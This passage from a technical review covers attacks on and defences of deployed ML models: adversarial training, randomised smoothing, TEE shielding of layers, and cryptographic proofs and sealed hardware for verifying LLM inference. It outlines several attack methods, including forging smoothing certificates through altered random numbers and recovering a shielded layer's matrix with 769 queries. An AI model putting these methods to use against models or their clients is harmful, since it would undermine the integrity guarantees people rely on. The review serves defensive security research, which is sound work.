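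Compiling a model into a form without gradients does not help much either. *REOM* (2024) converted 92.6% of 244 models from real apps back into a form that can compute gradients. PGD attacks on the recovered models succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for ordinary black-box attacks.

The difference between those two figures is the best evidence that possession matters, but it probably overstates how much secrecy helps, because black-box attacks can succeed more than 10% of the time. Another 2024 attack in the review fed inputs to each app, recorded the answers and trained a substitute model on them. It succeeded 66.6% of the time on average across ten apps. *GenDroid* (2023) evaded Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps, in 99.12% of attempts with an average of 77 queries. These attacks had different targets, so their success rates are not directly comparable, but they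 show that an owner who keeps the weights secret still needs a model that can withstand attack.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the most direct way to get such a model. The owner attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers to the attacked inputs. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average error small. Adversarial training, in the form that Madry and colleagues made standard, looks for weights that make the worst nearby error small:

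min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The attacker solves the inner maximization problem, and the owner solves the outer minimization problem. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates the solution with PGD. For each batch of pictures, the program attacks the pictures using the current weights, then updates the weights on the attacked pictures with their correct labels. With 20 attack steps, each update takes about 21 gradient computations instead of one. The owner does this extra computation only once, during training. The finished model is no larger or slower than an ordinary one of the same design, which makes the method attractive for phones.

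Hardening usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, and the linear classifier shows one reason. The worst change within ε lowers the correct answer's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If an input value points towards the right answer by μ on average, each unit of weight on it adds μ to the average score but lets an attacker subtract ε, so the weight is useful under attack only if μ is greater than ε. The classifier's score of +0.5 could have come from 1,000 input values, each with a weight of 0.1 and each pointing the right way by 0.005, since 0.1 × 0.005 × 1,000 = 0.5. Together these values are useful evidence, but adversarial training with ε = 0.01 would discard all of them because 0.005 is less than ε.

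Deep networks are more complicated, but Queyrut and colleagues cite several studies that found the same trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. They also cite work in which adversarial training occasionally made a model more vulnerable.

The protection covers only the kind of change used in training. A sticker that changes a few pixels a lot exceeds the limit of 0.031 per pixel, and the trigger of a backdoor planted earlier may exceed it too. Even within the limit, the protection is unproven, because PGD may have missed the worst change and a better attack may find it.

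Attackers who rely on transfer can adapt too, by choosing a substitute model to suit the target. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested attacks computed on one image classifier, the substitute, and used against another. In some tests, attacks on a hardened target transferred much better from a hardened substitute. But two attacks did better on ImageNet from an ordinary substitute. An attacker can therefore gain from knowing whether the target is hardened, which gives owners some reason not to publish their defences.

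### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee that no cleverer gradient attack can break. Instead of running the model f once, the program adds random noise to the input many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then the smoothed prediction cannot change for any input within a distance

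R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. This is the formula given by Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, who credit Cohen and colleagues with the proof.

Take σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28,

R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

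If the decision boundary is flat and 90% of the noisy copies fall on one side of it, the input must be 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary. With a standard deviation of 0.5, an attacker has to move the input 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64 before the other answer wins half of the votes. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other shape of boundary is worse for the defender, so the guarantee holds within this radius for any f, even if the attacker can read every weight.

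The radius is a straight-line distance across all of a picture's colour values, so it covers only a small change to each value if the attacker changes them all. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a radius of 0.64 covers an even change of 0.64/√3,072 ≈ 0.012 per value, or about three brightness steps. The PGD attack above moved each value by up to eight steps, a total distance of up to 1.72, which this certificate would not cover. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to classify. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can have a large radius.

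The program has to estimate pA by sampling. Certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 runs of the model, according to Dahiya and colleagues. That many runs may be acceptable for one satellite image, but not for a phone that has to recognise a face in a fraction of a second.

Attackers have adapted by searching outside the region the certificate covers. Dahiya and colleagues describe work by Cullen and colleagues, who used the certified radius to rule out that region and found adversarial examples more successfully than earlier attacks had. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues had found that the chance of an adversarial example was 17% when the attacker could change the input by up to 1.5 times the radius, and 53% at twice the radius. These attacks don't break the guarantee, but overstating the radius is dangerous because adversarial examples can then lie inside the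 region claimed to be safe.

### Hiding the gradients

Some owners try to block PGD by hiding the gradients, a method known as gradient masking. *Robust Machine Learning Systems* (Shafique, Naseer and colleagues, 2021) lists it as a standard defence, along with adversarial training and input filters. On phones, owners can scramble the weights or keep some layers in the chip's trusted execution environment (TEE).

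*Pelta* (2023), which Queyrut and colleagues developed further in their longer paper, shields the first layers of the network. Write u = h(x) for the output of those layers. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient that PGD needs is

∇ₓL = J(x)ᵀ ∇ᵤL,

where the matrix J(x) contains the effect of each input value on each value of u. The attacker can read the later layers and compute ∇ᵤL, and so knows how u ought to change. Without J(x), the attacker does not know which pixels to alter to change it that way.

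Pelta needs little protected memory. For a large vision transformer, it hides 1.34% of the model and uses about 15 megabytes, while phone TEEs may offer no more than 30. The table shows the share of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that each model still classified correctly under PGD and under APGD, a stronger version that adjusts its step size automatically.

| Model | PGD, no shield | PGD, shielded | APGD, no shield | APGD, shielded |
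|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT-L/16) | 1.2% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 90.6% |
| Convolutional network (ResNet-56) | 0.0% | 81.3% | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| Convolutional network (BiT-M-R101x3) | 0.0% | 74.1% | 0.0% | 57.3% |

Queyrut and colleagues also tested a pair of models, a vision transformer and a BiT network, with one chosen at random to classify each picture. When they shielded both, the pair classified 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under an attack designed to fool both at once. When they shielded only the transformer, the attack concentrated on the BiT network and cut its accuracy to 0.3%, which lowered the pair's accuracy to 49.7%.

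These apparently excellent results come from tests against weak attackers. The attackers used an untrained, randomly initialised stand-in in place of J(x). Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already described a better method in 2018, in which the attacker trains a small network g to imitate the hidden layers and then computes the gradient through g. Queyrut and colleagues discuss this attack and suggest that limited time and training resources would constrain it, but they leave testing it to future work. They also leave open whether an attacker could use the first layers of a similar public model.

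For the vision transformers, there may be an even simpler attack. The shielded layers cut the picture into patches, multiply each patch by a fixed matrix and add fixed numbers. If one pixel value changes, the output changes by the size of that change times one row of the matrix. The rest of the model uses this output in ordinary memory, so an attacker who can read it there could recover the matrix row by row. A 16-by-16 colour patch has 768 values, so 769 runs of the model would be enough, one with the original picture and one for each changed value. The attacker would then have J(x) exactly, and the shield would no longer protect against PGD. Queyrut and colleagues did not test this attack, and until somebody does, their high scores for the transformers should be treated as weak evidence that the shield works.

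Partial shielding has also done badly against attackers who try to copy the model. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, tested five ways of choosing what to hide, one of which shields the first four layers. Their attackers combined the exposed layers with a public pre-trained model and a small number of queries. The resulting copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies made when the whole model was hidden, compared with 4.24 times when nothing was hidden. Zhang and colleagues measured model theft and leaks of training data, and did not test adversarial examples. But an attacker can compute gradients on a good copy, and adversarial examples made this way may well transfer to the original model.

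They blame the usual practice of training the model first and deciding what to hide afterwards, when private information has already spread through all the weights. Their design, TEESlice, starts with a public model, trains small private additions to it and hides all of those. In their tests, it protected the model as well as hiding everything did, with less than a tenth of the computation earlier designs needed. *TensorShield* (2025) is meant to give the same level of protection by hiding the most critical parts of the model. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026), Saini, Jiang and Liu broke both the secrecy and the integrity checks of several designs that partially shielded large language models and reused a small set of secret numbers to save time.

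Even perfect shielding would only turn a white-box attacker into a black-box attacker, who still sees the final answers. Queyrut and colleagues concede that Pelta does not protect against black-box attacks.

### Tolerating damaged weights

A model owner can also harden a model against changes to its weights. The simplest method limits the size of each neuron's output. In the earlier example, a flip added about 6,554 to a neuron's sum. If the program caps every output at 6, that neuron passes only 6 to the later layers, and the damage stays small.

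Another method stores the weights in a format where no single bit has much effect. With one-bit weights, each weight is either +s or −s, so flipping its bit changes it by only 2s. The owner can also flip bits during training, so that the model learns to rely on many weights rather than a few. This resembles adversarial training, except that the weights are changed instead of the inputs.

All of these methods can make the undamaged model less accurate. A limit on outputs sometimes cuts off a large value that was correct, and a one-bit weight cannot represent the difference between strong and weak evidence. But the methods should protect well against the random flips and single huge weights that reduced image classifiers to 0.1% accuracy.

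These defenses protect much less against an attacker who chooses the bits carefully. *OneFlip* enlarges a weight in the last layer, after any limit on the neurons' outputs would have been applied. *TFL* looks for changes that leave most answers intact, so no value in the model has to look extreme. GPUBreach altered the arithmetic library and left the weights undamaged.

### The hardened model has to be the one that runs

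The main objection to this view is that its guarantees apply only to one particular set of weights and one procedure for using them. If the operator runs something else, the guarantees do not cover the client's answer.

The risk that someone replaces the hardened model depends on the setting. A hospital or a car's owner has little reason to replace it, so the hardened model probably does run. The danger there comes mainly from outsiders with hostile inputs, and hardening is the right defence against them. An anonymous provider in a marketplace may have a financial reason to replace the model. An adversarially trained model costs as much to run as an ordinary one of the same size, so the provider would save money only by switching to a smaller model. A smoothed model costs thousands of times as much per answer as an ordinary one, which gives the provider a strong reason to replace it.

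Dahiya and colleagues showed that an operator can falsify a smoothing certificate without touching the model, by controlling the random numbers. Computers usually produce noise with a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output looks random, and then shape that output into a bell curve. If the generator produces too many values near zero, the noisy copies stay too close to the original picture and the model gives the same answer for too many of them. In the example with σ = 0.5, raising the apparent pA from 0.9 to 0.99 and lowering pB to 0.01 increases the radius from 0.64 to 1.16. The client then trusts the prediction to hold under changes that could reverse it.

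They altered the default generator of NumPy, a widely used numerical library, and certified 500 CIFAR-10 pictures. Their headline result, a radius 81 times too large, comes from a version that makes all the noise positive, which a statistical test detects easily. The version hardest to detect inflated the radius by at least half for about 7% of the pictures, and by a factor of six at most. Its noise passed a standard test for a bell curve on 5,000 samples. The usual NIST tests for random number generators caught it reliably only on streams of more than 100,000 bits, although three of the tests that can catch it have a recommended minimum of 100 bits. The altered generators barely changed the model's accuracy, so a client who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

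A hostile operator who controls the whole machine doesn't need this attack, because they can simply report a false radius. The attack matters when somebody has checked the model and the certification program but not the software they run on. Dahiya and colleagues note that Rowhammer bit flips could also alter the random numbers.

Better tests would help. Dahiya and colleagues recommend running several tests on about 100,000 samples of the noise itself. No single test caught all their attacks, and one rejected the unaltered generator. The NIST suite takes hours, so it cannot run alongside every prediction. A client could add the noise before sending the pictures, but Dahiya and colleagues point out that an operator could use an image-generating model to replace that noise with its own.

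The operator can also run fewer noisy copies. If 10,000 copies all get the same answer, pA is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.60 when σ = 0.5. If the operator runs only 100 copies and they all agree, the lower limit on pA is 0.933 and the correct radius is 0.75. An operator who runs 100 copies but reports a radius of 1.60 saves 99% of the computation, and the client receives the same answer and certificate that an honest operator would send.

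## Second view: require a mathematical proof of each answer

On the second view, an operator would have to send a proof of inference with every answer, so it could not pass off 100 noisy copies as 10,000. The client checks the proof with a short program and doesn't have to trust the operator, the chip maker or whoever guards the building. In *Sable*, which describes a proof system from the company MoonMath.ai, Solberg (2026) argues that only a cryptographic proof lets anyone check an answer at any later time, without the weights or any assumptions beyond cryptographic ones.

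The client also doesn't need to know what might have gone wrong. If a swapped model, a flipped bit or a damaged arithmetic library changes the answer, the operator cannot produce a valid proof of the changed answer. A proof can cover the random numbers too. Solberg's system draws them from a seed that depends on a number the client supplies, so the operator cannot secretly choose numbers that suit it.

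### What a proof has to guarantee

The operator is the prover, who makes the proof. The verifier, usually the client but possibly an auditor, checks it. Before serving any requests, the prover publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the weights. Finding different weights that produce the same string is computationally infeasible, so the prover cannot change the model afterwards without publishing a new commitment.

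A proof system should have three properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier. Soundness means that a prover with a false claim fails, except with a tiny probability called the soundness error. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing from the proof except that the claim is true, which lets a company prove its answers without revealing its weights. Checking the proof should also take much less work than running the model.

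A commitment does not by itself identify a model. If the weights are public, anyone can download them and recompute the string to check that it matches. If the weights are secret, the client learns only that the same committed weights produced every answer. This is still useful, because an independent evaluator can test the committed model and customers can later confirm that their answers come from the same model.

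### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and there is a much cheaper way to check a matrix product than to compute it again. Rūsiņš Freivalds described it in the 1970s. Suppose an operator claims that C is the product of A and B, where

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] and C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]].

The last entry of C should be 50. The client picks a random vector r, which the operator must not know in advance, and compares A(Br) with Cr. For r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15), so

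A(Br) = (41, 93), but Cr = (41, 94),

and the client rejects C. For r = (1, 0), both sides come to (19, 43) and the error escapes, because r multiplies the column that contains it by zero.

If the client picks only zeros and ones, the check misses this error half the time. It misses far fewer errors if the client works in a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 with arithmetic modulo a large prime p. Any false C differs from AB in at least one entry. Whatever the other entries of r are, only one value of the entry that multiplies this error makes the two sides agree in that row. The chance of a miss is therefore at most 1/p. With p = 2^61 − 1, that is about 4 in 10^19.

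For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the usual multiplication takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check about 50 million. But the client needs the weights and every intermediate result, which for a large network is a great deal of data to send. (Slalom, a design covered in the next section, gets around this by running the check inside sealed hardware.)

### The sum-check protocol

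The sum-check protocol lets a verifier check a long sum while computing very little of it. The dot product of two lists is such a sum, and a matrix product consists of many dot products. Take the weights 1, 2, 3, 4 and the inputs 5, 6, 7, 8, whose dot product is 5 + 12 + 21 + 32 = 70. Number the four positions in binary with two bits, x₁ and x₂. The polynomial 1 + 2x₁ + x₂ then gives the weight at each position, and 5 + 2x₁ + x₂ gives the input. Their product is

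g(x₁, x₂) = (1 + 2x₁ + x₂)(5 + 2x₁ + x₂),

and the dot product is the sum of g over the four positions. Suppose the prover claims that it is 71.

In the first round, the verifier asks for the polynomial h(x₁) = g(x₁, 0) + g(x₁, 1) and checks that h(0) + h(1) equals the claimed total. The true polynomial, 8x₁² + 28x₁ + 17, gives 17 + 53 = 70 and would fail the check, so the prover sends a false one, such as 8x₁² + 29x₁ + 17, which gives 17 + 54 = 71, the claimed total. The verifier then picks a random number, say 10, and substitutes it for x₁. The false polynomial gives 1,107 and the true one gives 1,097. The prover has passed the first check but must now defend a new false claim, that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) is 1,107.

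In the second round, the prover needs a polynomial in x₂ whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1,107, and sends x₂² + 56x₂ + 525. The verifier picks 3 for x₂ and gets 702. No variables remain, so the verifier computes g(10, 3) directly, gets 24 × 28 = 672 and rejects the claim.

A lying prover escapes detection only if the verifier picks a number at which the false polynomial equals the true one. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at at most d points. With n rounds, the soundness error is therefore at most nd/p, or 4/p in this example. A list of a million entries takes only 20 rounds.

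### SafetyNets

In *SafetyNets*, Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) applied sum-check to whole neural networks, to their knowledge for the first time. Their protocol works backwards from the answer. The client turns the claimed scores of the last layer into a polynomial and evaluates it at a random point. Sum-check reduces this value to two others, one from the layer's weights and one from the output of the layer before. The client knows the weights, so it can compute the first value itself. A second sum-check turns the other value into a claim about the preceding layer. This repeats until the claim concerns the input, which the client has, and the client never has to receive the intermediate results.

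The tests used networks of three and four layers on handwritten digits and speech. Producing the proof added less than 5% to the server's work, and checking it took the client 8 to 80 times less time than running the network. The client and server exchanged less than 8 kilobytes, and the chance of a wrong answer passing the check (the soundness error) was below 2^−30.

These figures look far better than those of any current system for language models, but the task was much easier. The client held the weights, so the server did not have to hide them or commit to them. Each neuron squared its input, because a square is already a polynomial, and the client computed the final step, which was not a polynomial. The overhead was also spread over batches of inputs, and one wrong answer made the client reject the whole batch.

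SafetyNets needed a live exchange between client and server. Newer systems usually replace the verifier's random picks with a hash of everything the prover has sent so far. This produces a single file that anyone can check, but a cheating prover can keep trying in private until the hash produces a pick that lets a false answer pass. An error of 2^−30 would then be too large, because a computer can make a billion attempts. Solberg calculates an error of 2^−103 for Sable.

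### Activations, softmax and rounding

Sum-check handles addition and multiplication of whole numbers in a finite field. But language models use fractions, non-polynomial activation functions, and softmax, which turns scores into proportions using exponentials and division.

Quantization deals with the fractions. With a scale of 100, a weight of 0.37 becomes 37 and an input of 1.52 becomes 152. Their product is 5,624, now on a scale of 10,000, so the model has to divide by 100 and round down to 56. Division with rounding is not a polynomial either. The prover instead supplies the result and the remainder and proves that

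5,624 = 100 × 56 + 24,

with a remainder between 0 and 99. Without the limit on the remainder, the prover could claim 55 with a remainder of 124.

A subtler problem is that numbers larger than p wrap around. Modulo 101, for example, 60 + 50 equals 9, so a prover could pass off 9 as the sum. Small primes make proofs fast, but the numbers in a language model come close to that size. Sable uses a prime of about 2^31, and a single one of its dot products can reach 2^29. Solberg therefore has to prove at every step that the numbers stay within limits.

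For activation functions, the prover and verifier agree on a table that lists the output for every possible input, and the prover shows that each input–output pair comes from the table. The proof can check all the pairs together by combining each pair into one number a and comparing two sums at a random Z. The first is the sum of 1/(Z − a) over all lookups, and the second is the sum of m/(Z − t) over the table, where m is the number of times the prover used entry t. If the lookups are 3, 3 and 5, both sums are 2/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5). If the table ends at 7, a false lookup of 9 would add 1/(Z − 9) to the first sum, and nothing in the second could match it.

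Even this has a gap when there are very many lookups. Counts in the finite field are modulo p, so a prover who repeated the same false lookup exactly p times would add zero to the count. Sable needs about 7 × 10^11 lookups for a text of 16,384 tokens, which is more than 300 times its prime p. Solberg closes the gap by splitting the lookups into groups of at most 2^30.

Softmax combines these methods. The prover identifies the largest score, looks up the exponential of each score's distance from it, adds up the results and proves the division with a remainder. This is slow because there are so many scores. A model compares each token with all the tokens before it, many times in every layer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) measured proving times for four models with between one and two billion weights, on texts of 512 tokens. Softmax took 56–64% of the proving time. The linear layers took only 4.1–6.0 seconds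 of a total of 41–59, even though their matrix multiplications make up most of the computation in ordinary inference.

### Current systems for language models

Progress has been fast. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, reports a proof for GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, in about 22 seconds on a CPU. According to Solberg, the 2024 system zkLLM took 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens on a model with 13 billion weights. *DiFR* (2025) repeats a much higher estimate for zkLLM, 18 days of proving and 23 days of commitments for a 2,000-token answer. That estimate multiplies the time for one run by 2,000, which appears to be wrong because the 803 seconds already cover 2,048 tokens and the prover commits to a model only once.

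Once a model has written an answer, the prover can check all the answer's tokens together. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove complete answers from GPT-2 and Gemma 3. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds proofs from reusable parts, one for each type of operation, so a new model does not need a new proof system.

Anthropic published FlashProve in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. FlashProve has proved answers from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the largest model whose answers have been proved so far. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the main measurements. The start-up Attestable claimed still smaller proofs in August, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* found that Attestable had named no proof system and released nothing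 that outsiders could run.

Two other designs omit the full proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* has the verifier check a few randomly chosen parts of the computation. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) divides the work between two servers.

| System | Model | Proving speed and hardware | Proof size and checking time | Assumptions and limits |
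|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token | 110 tokens per second on one H100 and 24 CPU cores | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens; 17–21 s | Integer version of the model; at most 1,024 tokens |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 s (44 per second) on one RTX PRO 6000 | 141 MB; 19 s | Integer version of the model; not zero-knowledge |
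| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53–77 tokens per second on one H100 | 4.6–8.3 MB; 0.16–0.65 s | The company's own early figures; method undisclosed |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | 174 and 86 tokens per minute; up to 1,855 when several machines share the work | 1–3.7 s to check | Zero-knowledge; covers every generated token |
| OpenLLM | Models assembled from standard operations | Competitive with interactive systems, by its designers' account | Smaller and cheaper to check than earlier proofs, by the same account | Zero-knowledge; no live exchange needed |
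| Lightweight proofs | Llama-2-7B | Milliseconds on ordinary hardware | Somewhat larger than full proofs | Aimed at substantially different models; reveals parts of the model |
| Two-server outsourcing | Llama 2-70B | No server work beyond inference | The client stores 179 MB instead of 140 GB | Public weights; the two servers must not collude |

The speeds do not all measure the same thing. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that by default each FlashProve proof checks only one token, the one with the highest score after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. Most of its 110 tokens per second are therefore tokens the model reads rather than writes. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. A Sable proof covers every generated token, as well as the random choices and the decision to stop. However, Solberg's timed runs generated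 only 16 tokens after a long prompt.

Short tests can also mislead. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) ran DeepProve's software on 32 CPU threads and needed about 104 seconds for 16 tokens of GPT-2 Small, or 6.5 seconds per token. DeepProve's own figure works out to 0.34 seconds per token. The hardware may differ, but fixed costs probably explain part of the gap, because the proof for 32 tokens took only about 1.8 times as long as the proof for 4.

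### The cost compared with plain inference

Proving an answer still takes far more computing time than producing it. A Sable proof takes 41–50 times as long as running the same integer model in Solberg's own software, and about 90 times as long as running a standard 8-bit version in SGLang, a widely used serving program. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve takes about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving, rising to 94 times at the heaviest load tested. These ratios are much lower than the 1,000 or more that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* gave as typical in March 2026.

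If proving an answer takes 72 times as much GPU time as generating it, a company that proved every answer would need 72 extra GPUs for each one that serves customers. Proving one request in a hundred would add about 72% to its GPU bill. The fourth view is based on auditing only some requests. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents of rented GPU time, which a hospital or a safety evaluator could easily pay for a single important answer.

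Splitting the proof among machines reduces the delay but not the total computation. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately so that many machines can work at once, and each layer's proof takes up about 6.9 kilobytes. According to noze, however, NanoZK's complete measurements only cover layers up to 128 values wide, far narrower than those of a large language model.

### Does this work for the largest models?

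Critics doubt that proofs can scale to frontier models, and the length of the text is a bigger obstacle than the number of weights. FlashProve stops at 1,024 tokens and Attestable at about 16,000. Sable handled 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds but ran out of GPU memory at twice that length. Gemma 4 31B accepts about 16 times as many tokens as Attestable's prover, and a text that long has 256 times as many attention scores. Attention accounts for about half of Sable's work at 16,384 tokens. If Sable had enough memory and its proving time grew in proportion to the work, a text 16 times as long would take about 136 times as long to prove, or about 15 hours.

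Defenders can reply that such estimates soon go out of date. According to Anthropic's report, as cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on Maverick. FlashProve, at its average speed, takes about 9 seconds. Many newer models also compare most tokens only with their near neighbours, which Solberg expects would remove most of the computation needed for attention. Still, UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy FlashProve. Proofs now look practical for selected answers of moderate length, but not for every message of a large chatbot.

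### The proved model may not be the deployed one

FlashProve and Sable prove answers from an integer version of the model, but most services run the original in floating-point arithmetic. The two versions often disagree. On Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different next token from the 16-bit original at 13.7% of positions, compared with 4.5% for a standard 8-bit version. FlashProve's version of Maverick differed from its original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text.

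If each token had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, the two versions would agree on every token of a short, 100-token reply less than once in a thousand times. They probably agree more often than that, because models usually assign higher probability to text they write themselves, but an honest operator who served the original would still often be unable to prove its answers. Song adds that a failed proof can leak information, because whether it fails depends on the hidden numbers inside the model.

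Solberg's answer is to serve the integer model. His serving software generated text slightly faster than the 8-bit version for a single user, and at 79% of its speed for 32 users at once. Processing long prompts for those 32 users took 2.7 times as long. The integer model scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the original. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 88.0%, compared with 88.6% for the original. Many customers would accept those lower scores if the operator told them which version they were buying.

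Song prefers to leave the service unchanged and prove that its floating-point results stay within agreed rounding limits. The operator commits to a record of the computation and proves only a random sample of its blocks. If half the blocks are bad, a sample of 105 misses them all with probability 2^−105. Even if the operator secretly tries 2^64 times to get such a sample, the chance of success is at most 2^−41.

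The drawback is a wide tolerance. At Song's default settings, an operator could skip almost half of the computational work, or replace almost half of the generated tokens, and still pass every time. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6. Song argues that real cheating is more extensive, since an operator who sends a request to a cheaper model makes every block bad. That is plausible for an operator who wants to save money. But Song explicitly excludes small changes from the guarantee, which therefore offers little protection against an operator who wants to change a few particular words.

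### What the cheaper schemes give up

The lightweight proofs weaken the guarantee in another way, by checking only a random part of the computation. The server commits to the value of every neuron. The verifier picks a random neuron in the last layer and recomputes its value from the neurons that feed into it. It then picks one of those at random and repeats the check, continuing back to the input. Checking neurons at random from the whole network worked badly because differences between models often appeared only in the late layers, so most checks passed.

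This test relies on the observation that if two neural networks give very different answers, their internal values must also differ. It therefore aims to catch an operator who ran a substantially different model. The evidence that it also catches an operator who invents internal values to suit a chosen answer is only experimental. Several natural ways of forging the values failed, including one that used gradient descent. Earlier defences against adversarial examples also withstood the first attacks people tried, so these results deserve less confidence than a proof of soundness. The method seems best suited to operators who face many checks and a penalty for failing any of them.

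The scheme by Gupta and colleagues keeps a strong guarantee but needs two servers that do not collude. Either server may be malicious, neither learns the client's question, and the client can verify the answer with information that the model owner posts alongside the weights. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that methods for computing on hidden data usually add a lot of work, much of it communication when several parties share the task. The scheme avoids that overhead at the servers, which is a considerable gain. But a client who rents both servers through one marketplace may be unable to tell whether the same company owns them, and the scheme does not help with secret weights.

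### Trusting the checker

A client who accepts a proof still trusts the program that checked it. If that program is missing one condition, it can accept a false computation. When Solberg removed a size limit from Sable's prover and verifier, the system accepted a forged proof that it had previously rejected.

The FlashProve team reduced this risk by writing machine-checked proofs of its protocol in Lean, a language for formal mathematics, together with a slow reference verifier. The fast C++ verifier agreed with the reference verifier on every test proof but has no formal guarantee. Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that its paper, Lean protocol and running code match, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

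Some proof systems reveal information about the model. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's design, and according to Infobae, Anthropic has warned that the time a proof takes might reveal something about the weights. Each Sable proof discloses a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct a secret model. He therefore recommends the current version of Sable for auditors of models whose weights are already public.

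## Third view: run the model inside sealed hardware

Supporters of sealed hardware want to keep the operator out of the computation instead of checking the results afterwards. They run the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and rely on the chip's signed report of which software started there. Their best argument is speed. FlashProve takes about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving to prove an answer, whereas a well-tuned confidential GPU runs models with hundreds of billions of weights only a few per cent more slowly than usual.

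A TEE can run the original floating-point model without converting it to integers. It also protects every request and hides the prompts and weights from the operator. But the client has to trust the chip makers and believe that the hardware can resist attack by someone who can open the case.

### One session, step by step

The manufacturer burns a private signing key into each chip at the factory. NVIDIA states that no software, firmware or host system can read the key in its Blackwell GPUs. Certificates from the manufacturer let anyone tell a real chip's signature from one made by a program that imitates a chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's design, lists both a device identity key and an attestation key. In such schemes, the permanent identity key usually certifies the attestation key, which signs the reports.

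When a customer rents the machine, the main processor starts a confidential virtual machine. From the inside, this looks like an ordinary rented server, but the processor encrypts its memory with keys that the operator's software never has. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. As the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash, called the measurement, of the software it loads. The GPU starts in its own confidential mode and prepares a similar report.

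The verifier, who may be the model owner or the client, sends a new random number. The chips sign a report that contains this number and the measurements, so the operator cannot reuse an old report. The verifier follows the certificates back to the manufacturers and compares each measurement with a reference value, which is the hash the approved software should have. NVIDIA runs a service that makes this comparison.

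If everything matches, the model owner's key server releases the decryption key for the weights. Until then, the operator has only an encrypted file. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the GPU also withholds the keys for its encrypted link until attestation succeeds.

The virtual machine then decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so the driver encrypts each block and places it in a shared buffer for the GPU to fetch. The driver encrypts with AES-GCM, which adds a tag to each block so that any change can be detected. If an operator alters a block in the buffer, the result is an error instead of a wrong prediction. Blackwell GPUs also encrypt the data they send each other over NVLink.

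The client's prompts must also travel over an encrypted connection that ends inside the attested virtual machine. Otherwise the operator could pass the client's random number to a genuine sealed machine and answer the prompts from a different one. Including the connection's public key in the signed report prevents this.

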